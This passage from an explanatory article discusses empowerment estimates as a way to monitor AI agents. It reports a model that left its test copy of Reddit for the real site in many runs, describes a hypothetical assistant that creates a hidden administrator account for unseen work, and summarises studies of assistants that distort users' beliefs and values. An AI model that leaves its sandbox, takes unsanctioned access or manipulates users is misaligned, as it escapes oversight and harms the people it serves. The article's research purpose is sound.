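Typing valid log-in details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. (True empowerment can't be negative, but the estimate can.) The password mattered most, because a correct one opened pages the agent couldn't otherwise reach. The difference for usernames alone could have been due to chance.

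An agent's measured influence can also rise when it goes somewhere it shouldn't. While working on a copy of Reddit, Qwen2.5-32B left the test environment in 43 of 106 runs, usually for the real Reddit. Its empowerment was high, although it did badly on the tasks. Song and colleagues think the model was often confused about which site it was on, so this isn't evidence that it wanted more access. But an objective that rewarded such an agent for its own empowerment would also reward it for leaving the test environment.

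### Watching an assistant that serves someone else

A designer could apply the same kind of estimate to an assistant like Empower's by recording the user's actions and the assistant's actions separately. One estimate would measure how much the user's actions help predict later states when the assistant's actions are already known, and a second would measure how much the assistant's actions help when the user's are already known.

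If an assistant logs into a shop's system and shows the user how to change prices, the estimates of the user's influence and the assistant's might both rise. If it then creates a second administrator account and uses it for work the user never sees, only the estimate of its own influence would rise. A designer could inspect the record when such a gap appears, or subtract some of the assistant's influence from its reward.

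The estimate would miss some of the assistant's reach. A second account that the assistant never uses adds nothing to its effective empowerment. Song and colleagues note that empowerment also leaves out indirect influence over other people's beliefs and decisions, so an assistant that persuaded the user to change the prices might appear to have little influence of its own.

Song and colleagues propose EELMA as a screen for power-seeking and as a possible training objective for language-model agents, but leave the training to future work. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) trains agents to seek states of high empowerment, but the empowerment is the agents' own, and there is no user to help.

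An assistant with Heitzig and Potham's objective would have to calculate people's power, which requires a model of who is present, what each person can do and what would follow. In the nearest test from 2026, *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues asked five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to write such models from short descriptions. For nine simple games with a known correct version, 134 of 135 attempts ran properly, but only 28 matched that version exactly. The most common error was adding structure that didn't belong.

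Some mismatches may be harmless, because there are several ways to divide the same game into states. But an invented action could make a person look more powerful than they are, and the assistant would not protect the options of a bystander missing from the model. Djaffal and colleagues didn't train an assistant on the models they collected, so we don't know how much these errors would distort its behaviour.

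### What ordinary assistants do to people's judgement

Most language-model assistants aren't trained on empowerment. Researchers who have studied whether such assistants weaken people's control over their own lives use "disempowerment" and "agency" to mean judgement and self-direction, not the number of states a person can reach.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. It calls a person disempowered if their beliefs become inaccurate, their value judgements stop being their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Because this definition concerns outcomes rather than capacities, it includes someone who sends an AI-written message and regrets it, even though they could have written a different one, but excludes someone who forgets how to read a map because they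 rely on GPS.

A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for harm. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic reports severe cases in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases occurred in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type.

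About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of these harms, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. The coding tasks in the Empower study are therefore among the least likely to reveal this kind of problem. In some conversations about relationships, users repeatedly asked what to write to a partner and apparently sent the assistant's answers word for word.

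Sharma and colleagues also found signs that the harm had occurred, such as an expression of regret, in 0.048 percent of conversations for beliefs and 0.018 percent for actions. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so. The data come from one company's consumer product. The ratings are also rough, because although more than 95 percent fell within one level of a human's rating, the scale has only four levels.

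Users gave more approval than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Their approval fell below the usual level when they seemed to have acted against their values, but not when they had adopted false beliefs. These results are a reason not to train on approval alone, which supports methods like Empower, but they don't show that Empower would do better in a personal conversation. A strict threshold should stop Empower from writing a whole love letter. But if a user always sends whatever it drafts, their next message is easy to predict, so the threshold may not stop it.

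*HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 assistants on 3,000 simulated requests, 500 for each of six kinds of behaviour. A language model wrote the requests and another marked the answers. The table shows average scores out of 100.

| Behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Asks clarifying questions | 12.8 |
| Avoids manipulating the user's values | 41.6 |
| Corrects misinformation | 30.7 |
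| Leaves important decisions to the user | 38.7 |
| Encourages learning | 30.5 |
| Keeps social boundaries | 37.2 |

The scores depend on debatable views about what supports a person's agency. An experienced user might rather get a quick answer than a clarifying question, and Ellis and colleagues designed Empower partly to avoid interrupting people with questions. When 468 people marked a sample of the answers, they agreed only weakly with one another, though the automatic marker's scores agreed better with their average. The test covers only single replies, from models that are now old. More recently, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) also found relatively low scores for protecting users' agency and thinking.

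In one group of requests in Sturgeon and colleagues' test, the simulated user holds an unusual value, such as a love of palindromic numbers, and must choose between it and something conventional like money. The assistant scores well if it respects the unusual value. An assistant that maximized the user's options would have a reason to recommend the money, because money, unlike palindromes, increases what a person can do.
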